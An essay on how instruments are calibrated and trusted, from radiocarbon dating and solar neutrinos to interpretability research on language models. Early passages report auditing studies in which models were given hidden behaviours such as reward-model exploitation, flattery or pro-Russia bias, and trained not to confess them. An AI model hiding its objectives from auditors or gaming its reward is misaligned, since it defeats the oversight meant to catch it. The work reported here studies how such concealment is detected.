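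Tree rings broke it. By matching ring patterns in living and dead bristlecone pines in California, researchers could assign a calendar year to each ring without relying on radioactive decay. Hans Suess measured the radiocarbon in the rings, and from 1967 he published curves that reached back into the fifth millennium BC. The air had once contained more radiocarbon than the formula assumed. An excess of 10% makes a sample look younger than it is by

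8,267 × ln(1.1) ≈ 790 years

Most archaeologists had believed that the builders of western Europe's megalithic tombs copied models in the eastern Mediterranean. Archaeologists dated the eastern tombs through links to Egypt's written records, so correcting radiocarbon dates moved the European tombs back by centuries but didn't change the eastern dates. In *Before Civilization* (1973), Colin Renfrew argued that the oldest tombs in Brittany dated from before 4000 BC, which made them older than both the pyramids and their supposed models. Uncorrected radiocarbon dates had already cast doubt on the old theory, and the correction made it untenable.

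A calibration is reliable only for samples that resemble those used to make it. Rings from Californian pines can correct the radiocarbon date of French charcoal because winds mix the air worldwide. Doubts about this faded once ancient European oaks gave much the same calibration curve. Seashells need a separate correction because seawater contains older carbon, which typically makes them look about 400 years too old.

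Interpretability researchers calibrate their methods on models in which they have hidden something. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover this objective. Three succeeded, which is encouraging, but four attempts on one model are too few to estimate a useful success rate.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from one language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents describing it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess. An AI auditor questioned each model and could submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if at least one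 was right.

The auditor's success depended heavily on how the behaviours had been planted. Across all its tools, the auditor succeeded in an average of 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Tools that read or alter activations raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but slightly lowered it on models that had received the stronger training against confession. Shone and Dunlap's neuron readings helped much more in their trial, but their auditor was a more capable model, and their method could compare each modified model with its original.

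Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other training had altered in some narrow way, for instance by teaching false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on the same unrelated web text and calculated

δ = average of (activation in the altered model − activation in the original)

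for each of the first few tokens. When they added a multiple of δ back into the cake model, it answered ordinary requests with baking manuals. An AI auditor with access to such results identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. The best auditor that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting, since every training example shared a theme that the model could encode all the time. Broad training, the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training also removed most of the trace, although some models then learned the planted facts less well. A success rate from narrowly trained models could therefore greatly overstate an auditor's chance of finding something a model picked up during ordinary training.

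Tree rings could correct radiocarbon dates because the trees had grown in the same air as the samples. The equivalent for interpretability would be a structure that formed during ordinary training and whose content researchers can establish independently. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board comes close. The model developed it without being designed to, and the true board can be worked out from the moves. Few properties of a large language model can be checked this way.

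### Intervention and manufacture

Hacking asked in a 1981 essay why people believe what they see through a microscope. One of his examples was a tiny metal grid that biologists use to locate things on a slide. Its makers draw the grid large, with a letter in each square, shrink the drawing by photography and deposit metal in the pattern. Through a microscope, the same grid and letters appear. Hacking thought it would be perverse to doubt the image, because people had made the grid with exactly that pattern.

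He also stressed that biologists alter the cells they are looking at, by injecting fluid or staining them, and see the image change as they expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this helps explain why they kept trusting their images after Ernst Abbe discovered that diffraction is essential to how a microscope works. The theory of the instrument had changed, but injecting a cell still made it visibly swell.

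The metal grid is weak evidence because it can't reveal errors introduced by preparing cells for the microscope. Mesosomes were an error of this kind, so an electron microscope that showed them would also have shown the grid perfectly.

Researchers can also build parts of a neural network by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites work on the neurons that respond to curves in an image-recognition network. To test their explanation of these neurons, researchers replaced them with simple hand-built versions. Unlike a test on a compiled network, this checks an explanation of structure that the network learned in training.

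Still, a replacement can do the same job in a different way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one whose intermediate steps also match. Two pupils may both say that 7 × 8 is 56, one by adding sevens and the other from memory. Researchers can observe a network's intermediate values exactly, so they can compare those as well as the outputs.

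Changing activations is more common than building replacements, but it can put a network into a state it would never enter by itself. One tool that Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor added a direction meant to make the model more honest. The altered models often reported faults they did not have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% with chat alone to 22.3% with the tool.

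The outcome can also depend on the value researchers insert. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components of their networks with average values, only those in the planted circuit affected the output, but when they inserted zeros, components outside it seemed to matter too. This may be because the planted circuits are slightly incomplete, but many researchers already considered zeros unreliable, because a component may never output zero in normal use.

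Interventions don't depend on planted answers, so researchers can apply them to whatever a network has learned. But they must make sure the altered state is one the network might plausibly enter. Swapping in a value from another real input is safer than inserting zeros or pushing hard in one direction, though two ordinary values can still form a combination that never occurs.

### Agreement between different instruments

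Hacking's other argument concerned dense bodies, small dots that electron microscopes show in blood platelets. A fluorescence microscope, which uses light, shows dots in the same arrangement. If the dots were artifacts, two unrelated physical processes would have to produce the same false pattern, which Hacking considered a preposterous coincidence.

*Instrumental Perspectivism* (Mitchell, 2019) discusses a modern case, the shapes of proteins. In nuclear magnetic resonance, researchers place a protein in solution inside a strong magnetic field and disturb its hydrogen nuclei with a radio pulse. The nuclei give off radio signals as they realign, and because neighbouring nuclei shift each other's signals, researchers can work out how far apart they are. The other main method, X-ray crystallography, scatters X-rays from a crystal of the protein. Magnetic resonance doesn't use the crystal, so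 a flaw in it could not affect its results. But both methods normally take the protein out of the cell, so agreement between them would not rule out an error caused by removing it.

Interpretability tools rarely differ that much. Probes, learned dictionaries and lenses all read the same activations, and many of them assume that features are directions. Different analyses can also disagree. Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies that interpreted the same phenomenon differently, even in small networks trained on algebra.

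Agreement between tests can also mean little. On activations from real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which they had restricted part of the dictionary to random values. Three common tests gave these scores:

| Test | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How easily the features can be described | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding chosen concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
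| Changing the model's behaviour through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results in the second column suggest that the three tests would have confirmed almost any dictionary, so the results in the first column alone are weak evidence for this one.

Comparing a reading of a model's activations with the model's behaviour is the closest interpretability comes to checking one instrument against another that relies on different physics. One of the models in *AuditBench* is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific laws. In one version of this model, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features related to regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy, and the answers revealed the bias. With a tool that only generated many varied prompts and used no activations,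 the auditor reached the same conclusion in 15 of 16 attempts.

This kind of agreement is convincing because an error in the autoencoder would not make the model criticise actual laws. The same check can also work on behaviour that nobody planted, but only if the auditor can trigger it. If a reading suggests a hidden behaviour and the model then acts normally, the reading may be false, or the auditor may not have found a question that triggers the behaviour.

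## Weighing a new reading against an established view

When a reading contradicts an established view, either the view or the instrument is wrong, and researchers are often unsure about both. The reading gives them some reason to doubt each, so they have to revise two beliefs at once. They can use probability theory to work out how much to revise each belief, provided they make some assumptions about how instruments fail.

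### A model of an unreliable instrument

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, gives a simple model of this situation. In simplified form, an instrument tests a hypothesis and returns "yes" or "no". The instrument has probability r of being reliable, in which case it always returns the right answer. If it is unreliable, it returns "yes" with probability a, whether the hypothesis is true or false.

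If the hypothesis is true, a "yes" can come from a reliable instrument or, by luck, from an unreliable one. If the hypothesis is false, a "yes" can come only from an unreliable one. The likelihood ratio of one "yes" is therefore

L = (r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)

Suppose specialists are 90% confident in an established view and 10% confident in its rival. A new instrument returns "yes" for the rival. Nobody knows the instrument well, so let r and a both be 0.5. Then L = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The rival's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so its probability rises from 10% to 25%.

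The same reading also changes how much the specialists should trust the instrument. If h is the probability they gave the rival beforehand, then

P(reliable | yes) = rh / (rh + (1 − r)a)

which here is 0.05 / 0.30, or 17%. Their trust in the instrument should fall from 50% to 17%, even though they should now take the rival more seriously than before. These two changes are compatible. A reliable instrument would return "yes" with probability h, and an unreliable one with probability a, so a "yes" counts against the instrument whenever h is smaller than a. Specialists who become suspicious of a tool because it contradicts them are not necessarily being stubborn.

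With a better instrument (r = 0.9) and everything else unchanged, L is 19, and a single "yes" raises the rival's probability from 10% to 68%. Researchers may therefore strengthen their claim more by spending a year testing their instrument on known cases than by collecting more readings with an instrument that others don't trust.

### Repeating a reading or changing the instrument

Researchers who want a second reading can use the same instrument again or a different one. In the model, an unreliable instrument returns "yes" twice with probability a², so two readings from one instrument have the likelihood ratio

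(r + (1 − r)a²) / ((1 − r)a²)

With r = a = 0.5, this is 5, which raises the rival's probability from 10% to 36%. If the second "yes" comes from another instrument whose faults are independent of the first one's, the two ratios multiply to give 3 × 3 = 9, and the rival's probability rises to 50%.

This result agrees with the variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy, which holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence. Many scientists routinely follow it, but Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions. If r is 0.1 and a is 0.2, the instrument is probably unreliable, but an unreliable one seldom returns "yes". Two "yes" readings from one such instrument raise the rival's probability from 10% to 30%, while one "yes" from each of two instruments raises it only to 21%.

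The reason is that repetition also tests the instrument. The first "yes" lowers trust in it from 10% to 5%. A weighted coin would return "yes" twice only 4% of the time, however, so the second "yes" raises trust to 22%, and the hypothesis benefits. Using a second instrument gives up this advantage. In the model, one instrument is better than two whenever

(1 − r)(1 − a) > 1/2

which can happen only if the instrument is more likely to be unreliable than reliable.

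Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable scientific instruments rarely behave like coins. If a hidden common cause makes an economist's correlation misleading, running the same command again will give the same misleading number. Claveau therefore assumes that an unreliable instrument either always returns "yes" or always returns "no", and a is the probability that it always returns "yes". Under this assumption, a second "yes" from the same instrument adds nothing, and two independent instruments are always better than one. The table gives the probability of a rival that started at 10%.

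| Readings, all "yes" | r = a = 0.5, random | r = a = 0.5, stuck | r = 0.1, a = 0.2, random | r = 0.1, a = 0.2, stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Two from one instrument | 36% | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| One from each of two | 50% | 50% | 21% | 21% |

Repeating a measurement is a good way to detect noise, but it rarely reveals an artifact, because the instrument produces the same error each time. A second scan of the dead salmon would probably have shown active voxels in different places, because the first result was noise. Riccioli's telescope, however, gave the stars the same false disks every night. With interpretability tools, the risk is mostly artifacts, since many of these tools return exactly the same answer when rerun on the same network and text.

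After ten agreeing answers from one instrument, with r = a = 0.5, the rival view's probability would be 99% under random failure but only 25% under stuck failure. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2021) criticises the original model because a long run of agreement never counts against the instrument's reliability. In the paper's own model, a sound instrument sometimes errs by chance, and a biased one tends to answer "yes" but doesn't always do so.

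The thesis fails in that model too, but less often. A shorter essay, *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, explains that repetition is better exactly when the biased kind of study has a higher likelihood ratio than the sound kind. Suppose a sound clinical trial detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. Its likelihood ratio is 16. A biased trial that never misses a real effect has a higher ratio only if its false-positive rate is below 6.25%, and a trial with so few false positives is hardly biased. So in most realistic cases, a different kind of trial is the better choice.

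Other exceptions have been harder to dismiss. Claveau found that when instruments are partly independent, for instance because they share one component, more independence sometimes weakens the support for a hypothesis if trust in each instrument is below about 18%. Landes (2020) replies in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent, and that these exceptions disappear under a simpler measure.

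Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, consider a different kind of variety, in which one instrument checks two different consequences of a hypothesis. The thesis can fail here even when the instrument is probably reliable. Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and each of two events is 20% likely if it is true and 10% likely if it is false. The instrument has an 80% chance of being reliable and a 10% chance of being stuck on "yes". When it reports the first event, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 14%. When it also reports the second, the probability falls to 12%. The two events are unlikely to occur together even if the hypothesis is true, so the instrument is now 91% likely to be stuck on "yes". Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

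The rule remains a good one for researchers with a surprising reading. Most exceptions arise only when the instruments fail at random, when hardly anyone trusts them, or when the predictions barely distinguish the hypothesis from its rival. Researchers usually do better to avoid such instruments and predictions than to work out how best to combine them.

### The missing solar neutrinos

The model allows only two explanations for a surprising reading, a true hypothesis or a bad instrument. For more than thirty years, physicists faced a case that had a third explanation.

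The Sun shines by fusing hydrogen into helium. Each helium nucleus it makes also produces two neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, including most of the Sun and the whole Earth. In 1964 the astrophysicist John Bahcall and the chemist Raymond Davis proposed to test this theory by counting solar neutrinos. Bahcall calculated how many should arrive. Davis filled a tank in a South Dakota gold mine with 390,000 litres of cleaning fluid, in which a neutrino occasionally turns a chlorine atom into radioactive argon. The first results came in 1968. Bahcall recalls in *Solving the Mystery of the Missing Neutrinos* that Davis found only about a third of the predicted argon. *Solar Neutrinos*, a history from the French particle physics institute IN2P3, gives the yield by the end of the 1970s as 0.39 atoms a day.

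Either the tank or the theory of the Sun could have been at fault. Finding a few atoms in a tank that size sounds implausible, so experimenters tested whether they could do it by producing argon in the tank with a neutron source and recovering it. CERN Courier lists this among several such checks. The solar theory was equally open to doubt, because its prediction depends heavily on the temperature at the Sun's centre, which nobody can measure directly. Bahcall notes that a 1% error in that temperature changes the predicted number of high-energy neutrinos by about 30%.

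Davis found no significant fault in the experiment, and Bahcall and others found none in the calculations. In 1997 astronomers used vibrations of the Sun's surface to measure the speed of sound throughout its interior, and the results matched the solar model to within 0.1%. Other detectors also recorded too few neutrinos, about 45% of the expected number in a water-filled detector in Japan and about 60% in two gallium detectors. Experimenters had checked the gallium detectors with artificial neutrino sources.

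The explanation was that neutrinos change type on the way to Earth. There are three types, and Davis's tank could detect only electron neutrinos. The Sun produces only that type, but many become muon or tau neutrinos before they arrive. Bruno Pontecorvo and Vladimir Gribov had proposed this in 1969, a year after the first results, but few physicists took it seriously.

The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, a tank of 1,000 tons of heavy water in a Canadian nickel mine, provided the decisive test. In heavy water, each hydrogen nucleus has an extra neutron. Only electron neutrinos can cause one reaction with these nuclei, but all three types can cause, equally well, a second reaction that splits the nucleus and frees the neutron. The physicist Herbert Chen had pointed out in 1985 that physicists could use the second reaction to count solar neutrinos whether or not they changed type.

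Ahmad, Allen and colleagues reported the results in 2002 in *Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation from Neutral-Current Interactions*. The detector registered only about 14% of the freed neutrons, but the team had calibrated it with a neutron source and could correct for the rest. They measured 1.76 million high-energy electron neutrinos per square centimetre per second, and 5.09 million high-energy neutrinos of all types together. The solar model had predicted 5.05 million. The Sun was producing about as many neutrinos as the model predicted, and about two thirds of them had changed type.

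### Why "tool or theory" was the wrong question

A prediction of how many neutrinos a detector will count is a product of three factors:

N = Φ × P × ε

Φ is the number of electron neutrinos the Sun sends towards the detector, ε is the fraction of electron neutrinos that the detector registers, and P is the fraction that are still electron neutrinos when they arrive. Physicists got Φ from solar theory and ε from tests of the detector. P was about a third, but most physicists took it to be 1, because the standard theory of particle physics treats neutrinos as massless, and massless neutrinos cannot change type.

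In the two-way model, this mistake makes evidence for the detector count against solar theory, and evidence for solar theory count against the detector, even though both are right. Suppose the hypothesis that the Sun produces far fewer neutrinos than solar theory predicts starts at 10%, and tests of the tank raise r to 0.99, with a still at 0.5. The missing neutrinos would then raise the hypothesis to 96%, although it is false. Now suppose that measurements of sound inside the Sun reduce its starting probability to 0.1%. The same reading would raise it only to 17%, but trust in the detector would fall from 99% to 17%, although the detector is sound.

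Using more detectors would make matters worse. Three independent detectors with r = 0.99, all reporting a deficit, would raise the probability of the false hypothesis from 0.1% to more than 99.9%. Using different instruments protects against faults in them, but not against the mistaken value of P that all these predictions shared.

The remedy is to include the third possibility from the start, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. If a change of type has a prior probability of 1%, an error in solar theory has a prior of 0.1%, and a single detector with r = 0.99 reports the deficit, the probability of a change of type rises to 63%. The probability of an error in solar theory rises to only 6%, and trust in the detector is 69%.

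The numbers in this example are invented, but physicists did reason in a similar way. Bahcall quotes a 1990 paper in which Howard Georgi and Michael Luke began by saying that the problem most likely "has nothing to do with particle physics". Sidney Drell later explained that the success of the standard theory "was too dear to give up". Bahcall thinks the delay was understandable, since thousands of laboratory experiments had confirmed the particle theory, while nobody had tested the solar model to high precision. That is a good reason to assign a low prior to neutrinos changing type. But few of those experiments could have tested whether neutrinos stay the same over 150 million kilometres, so the theory's general success was weaker support for P = 1 than it seemed.

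According to the Duhem–Quine thesis, an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. The prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, so its failure does not show whether the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is wrong. Some of the earlier reversals fit this pattern. Radiocarbon dates for early Egypt were wrong because of a mistaken assumption about the air, and the linear probe failed on Othello-GPT because of a mistaken assumption about how the network labels discs.

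Researchers can't list every assumption behind a prediction, but they can write out the ones they know, as in the formula for N, and ask what evidence supports each. They can also look for clues in the size of a discrepancy. The deficits in the chlorine, water and gallium detectors differed, and in 1990 Bahcall and Hans Bethe used the difference between the chlorine and water results to argue that new neutrino physics was necessary. The best option is a measurement in which the disputed factors cancel. The Sudbury team measured both ΦP, from electron neutrinos, and Φ, from all types, so dividing the first by the second gave P ≈ 0.35 without relying on solar theory's prediction of Φ.

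Auxiliary assumptions cause a further problem when the theory behind an instrument is related to the hypothesis under test. Bovens and Hartmann model this by making the instrument reliable only if a certain theory is true. Suppose the theory and the hypothesis each have a 50% chance of being true, and an unreliable instrument gives a "yes" half the time (a = 0.5). If the two are unrelated, a "yes" raises the hypothesis to 75%. If the theory is 80% likely when the hypothesis is true and 20% likely when it is false, a "yes" raises it only to 69%, because the instrument probably doesn't work if the hypothesis is false. For a hypothesis that starts at 10%, a similar connection can help slightly instead, raising the result from 25% to 27% if the theory is still 50% likely overall. The concern is therefore greatest when researchers use a tool to confirm something they already half believe, such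 as using a dictionary method that assumes features are directions as evidence that features are directions.

### Objections to the model

The most obvious difficulty is estimating r, because a new instrument has no long record and the result depends heavily on r. Researchers can at least calculate how reliable the instrument would have to be for one "yes" to raise a hypothesis from probability h to 50%. This requires L = (1 − h)/h. If a = 0.5, r must be 0.8 for a rival hypothesis held at 10% and 0.98 for one held at 1%. Specialists who disagree about r can then discuss whether the instrument's tests justify the required value.

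They also have to avoid counting the surprise twice. In the first example, the reading lowered trust in the instrument to 17%, and the result of 25% already includes that drop. A critic who now sets r to 0.17 and evaluates the same reading again would get 13%. This is the experimenter's regress in numerical form. They can break the regress only by estimating r from evidence other than the disputed reading.

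Tests on known cases supply such evidence, but how much they supply also depends on the type of failure. If an unreliable instrument answers at random, three correct "yes" answers raise r from 0.5 to 0.89. If it is stuck on one answer, they raise r only to 0.67, and more correct "yes" answers don't raise it further. An instrument stuck on "yes" would get all of these cases right, so the tests need at least one case where the correct answer is "no" to detect the fault.

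The formula for independent instruments also assumes that they share no errors. In the earlier example, two instruments with r = a = 0.5 together raised the rival view's probability to 50%. If there is a 20% chance that the two share a source of error, so that either both are reliable or both are unreliable and give the same reading, that probability drops to 40%. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Claveau points out that ICARUS, which checked the result, used a different detector but the same neutrino beam from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. ICARUS could therefore expose a fault in OPERA's detector, which turned out to be the problem, more easily than a fault in the beam.

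The model also treats an unreliable instrument as worthless, but a miscalibrated one becomes usable once someone knows the error. Claveau acknowledges that neither version of the model covers miscalibrated instruments, such as radiocarbon dating before the tree-ring correction.

Finally, the model accounts for errors in the new instrument but takes the established view's 90% as given. Suppose that specialists once considered the view and its rival equally likely, and that their confidence rests on one reading from an older method with r = 0.8 and a = 0.5. That reading has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the view from 50% to 90%. If someone then finds that the older method deserves only r = 0.5, the view falls to 75%, even before the new instrument is used. If a new instrument with the same r and a as the corrected older method then says "yes" for the rival, the two views end up at 50%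 each. Had nobody questioned the older method, the same result would have left the rival at 25%.

Established methods often deserve more trust, because people have had longer to find their faults. But age doesn't make up for a lack of tests, as the belief in parity and the surveys of the Amazon on foot showed. Where those tests are missing, a new instrument that has passed a few good ones may already have the better record.

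## How researchers came to believe that neurons are unreadable

By 2024 most interpretability researchers considered it settled that people cannot make sense of single neurons in a language model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the general belief, but disputes it. The view held that neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things, that superposition causes the mixing, and that a learned dictionary can undo it. Nearly all the evidence for these claims dates from 2020 to 2024, and much of it comes from models that were small even then.

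### Cats, cars and dogs

The best-known mixed neuron is one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. To test whether these images share some shape that people overlook, Olah and colleagues adjusted an image until the neuron responded strongly. The resulting images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that looked like a common element.

Neurons with several meanings make a network much harder to follow. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can study these separately.

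*Zoom In* also describes how one network came to mix different features in the same neurons. A layer in the middle of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, a neuron that looks for windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still tell dogs from cars as long as the two seldom appear in the same place.

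At that time the team saw mixed neurons as a serious obstacle but not as the norm. After thousands of hours studying single neurons, they believed that the typical neuron, or some combination of neurons, was understandable. The pessimistic view came later, with work on language models.

### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote that neurons that each respond to a single feature seemed rare in large language models. They trained networks small enough to understand completely to find out whether superposition could be the reason.

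The input is a list x of n numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, with only m numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of constants, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

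L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

With five features and m = 2, each feature's column in W can be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet. If two arrows are perpendicular, neither feature disturbs the other. Otherwise each adds something to the other's output, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. The sheet has room for only two mutually perpendicular arrows.

When all five features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones as perpendicular arrows and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

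Opposite arrows work because each feature adds only a negative number to the other's output, and ReLU turns that into zero. In a pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72° apart and their interference is positive, so the network also needs a negative b. Suppose that every arrow has length 1.2 and every entry of b is −0.45. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are zero, the outputs are

- for the active feature, 1.44 − 0.45 ≈ 1
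- for its two neighbours, 1.44 × cos 72° − 0.45 ≈ 0
- for the other two, 1.44 × cos 144° − 0.45, which is negative and becomes 0

The network can store five features in two numbers and recover the one that is active, but it fails when two features 144° apart both have the value 1. Their outputs fall to zero, and the feature between them, which is absent, comes out at 0.44. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. At a sparsity of 90%, two or more of the five are active on 8% of inputs, compared with 26% at 80%. Even a single feature comes out too weak if its value is well below 1. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks therefore use only a slightly negative b, which leaves some error.

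ReLU is essential. A version of the network without it never stored more features than it had dimensions.

### Why there is room for so many directions

Two dimensions make superposition look cramped, but language models have thousands. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, while the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. For two random directions, the probability that the cosine of the angle between them is further than ε from zero is at most

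2 exp(−nε²/2)

A set of N directions contains about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is below one when N is less than exp(nε²/4). A set of that size with no bad pairs must therefore exist. With ε = 0.1, which allows angles within about 6° of perpendicular, 4,096 dimensions have room for at least 28,000 directions. Doubling the dimensions to 8,192 raises that figure to nearly 800 million.

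This shows that a network could hold far more features than dimensions, not that a given network does. *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a follow-up that gives all features equal importance, says that a layer needs no superposition if it represents no more features than it has dimensions, because the features can then all be perpendicular. Researchers can count a real layer's dimensions, but they have no agreed way to count its features.

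### Scores for neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported the measurement that probably did most to settle the matter. The team trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To learn about the typical neuron, team member Adam Jermyn scored a sample of neurons and of features from a learned dictionary, without knowing which were which. A neuron or feature scored highly if Jermyn could form a confident and specific explanation that fitted both the text that activated it and the words it made more likely.

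The median neuron scored 0, which meant that Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median feature from the dictionary scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Jermyn looked at examples from the whole range of activations because many mixed neurons seem to respond to one thing if you look only at their strongest activations.

The high scores for features show that the same judge, using the same rules, could make sense of something in the layer. Still, Jermyn was the only judge, the sample contained just 162 neurons and features, and the network was tiny. Elhage and colleagues had treated a feature as something to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. On that definition, 512 mixed neurons are weak evidence about a model with hundreds of thousands.

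*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) covered far more neurons by automating the judgement. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, then used it to predict the neuron's activations. Each explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2, and just over 1,000 (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data.

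These numbers depend on the explainer as well as on the neurons. Let q be the share of neurons that have a simple meaning, and let d be the procedure's detection power, counting a high score as a detection. Ignoring undeserved high scores, the study measured only the product:

q × d ≈ 0.0033

Fewer than 1% of the neurons had a simple meaning if d was 0.5, but a third of them did if it was 0.01. Nobody had measured d, and OpenAI's findings suggest that it was low. GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did, stronger explainers got better scores, and the team found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had not understood. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless attributes the low scores partly to many neurons matching no concept people understand. That may be true, but a poor explainer would have produced the same scores.

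High scores were not reliable either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether neurons responded to all and only the text that GPT-4's explanations described. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and interventions found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role described. *DUNE* (2026) reports a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its description scores 0.93. So the 0.3% may include some mixed neurons.

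Other studies supported the pessimistic view less directly. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in copies of the model trained from different random starting weights, and presented this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour. But a neuron can have a clear meaning in one model without having a counterpart in another. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched seven language models for neurons that encode any of more than 100 properties. Many neurons in the early layers were polysemantic, and the models represented features there by combining a few of them. Yet it also found "a tremendous amount of interpretable structure" in neurons, a finding that the settled view tended to leave out.

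### The sparse autoencoder

If a network stores sparse features as overlapping directions, it may be possible to recover them. Mathematicians already knew from work on compressed sensing that a long list of numbers can often be reconstructed from a few measurements if most of its entries are zero. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an approximate way to recover the features without knowing their directions in advance.

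An SAE takes an activation vector x and approximates it as a sum of F learned directions dᵢ, with F usually much larger than the length of x:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The amount of each direction comes from a single layer of weights wᵢ and constants cᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Training adjusts all of these to reduce, on average over many activation vectors,

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) |dᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Including the length |dᵢ| prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by making fᵢ tiny and dᵢ very long.

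Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on their one-layer model. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The feature drew on many neurons, and the neuron whose activity matched it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers removed the feature's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. This was an independent check, because the SAE was trained only on the activations and not on their effect on the output. An SAE trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights produced many features for single words but few others that the researchers could explain.

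In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others seemed to represent sarcasm, deception and errors in code. Changing a feature's activation altered the model's behaviour in ways that fitted the feature's description.

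The largest dictionary had 34 million features, but only about 12 million of them were ever active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The rest, about 65%, were dead. Some of the dead features may represent very rare things, but the team expected better training to reduce their number. The guaranteed accuracy was also modest, since the reconstructions may have left up to 35% of the variation in activations unexplained.

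### Features that depend on the dictionary

*Towards Monosemanticity* found that the features an SAE learned depended on how many it could learn. An SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a code that writes computer files as strings of letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 features had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to strings that encode ordinary text. An SAE with 16,384 features had many more for base64.

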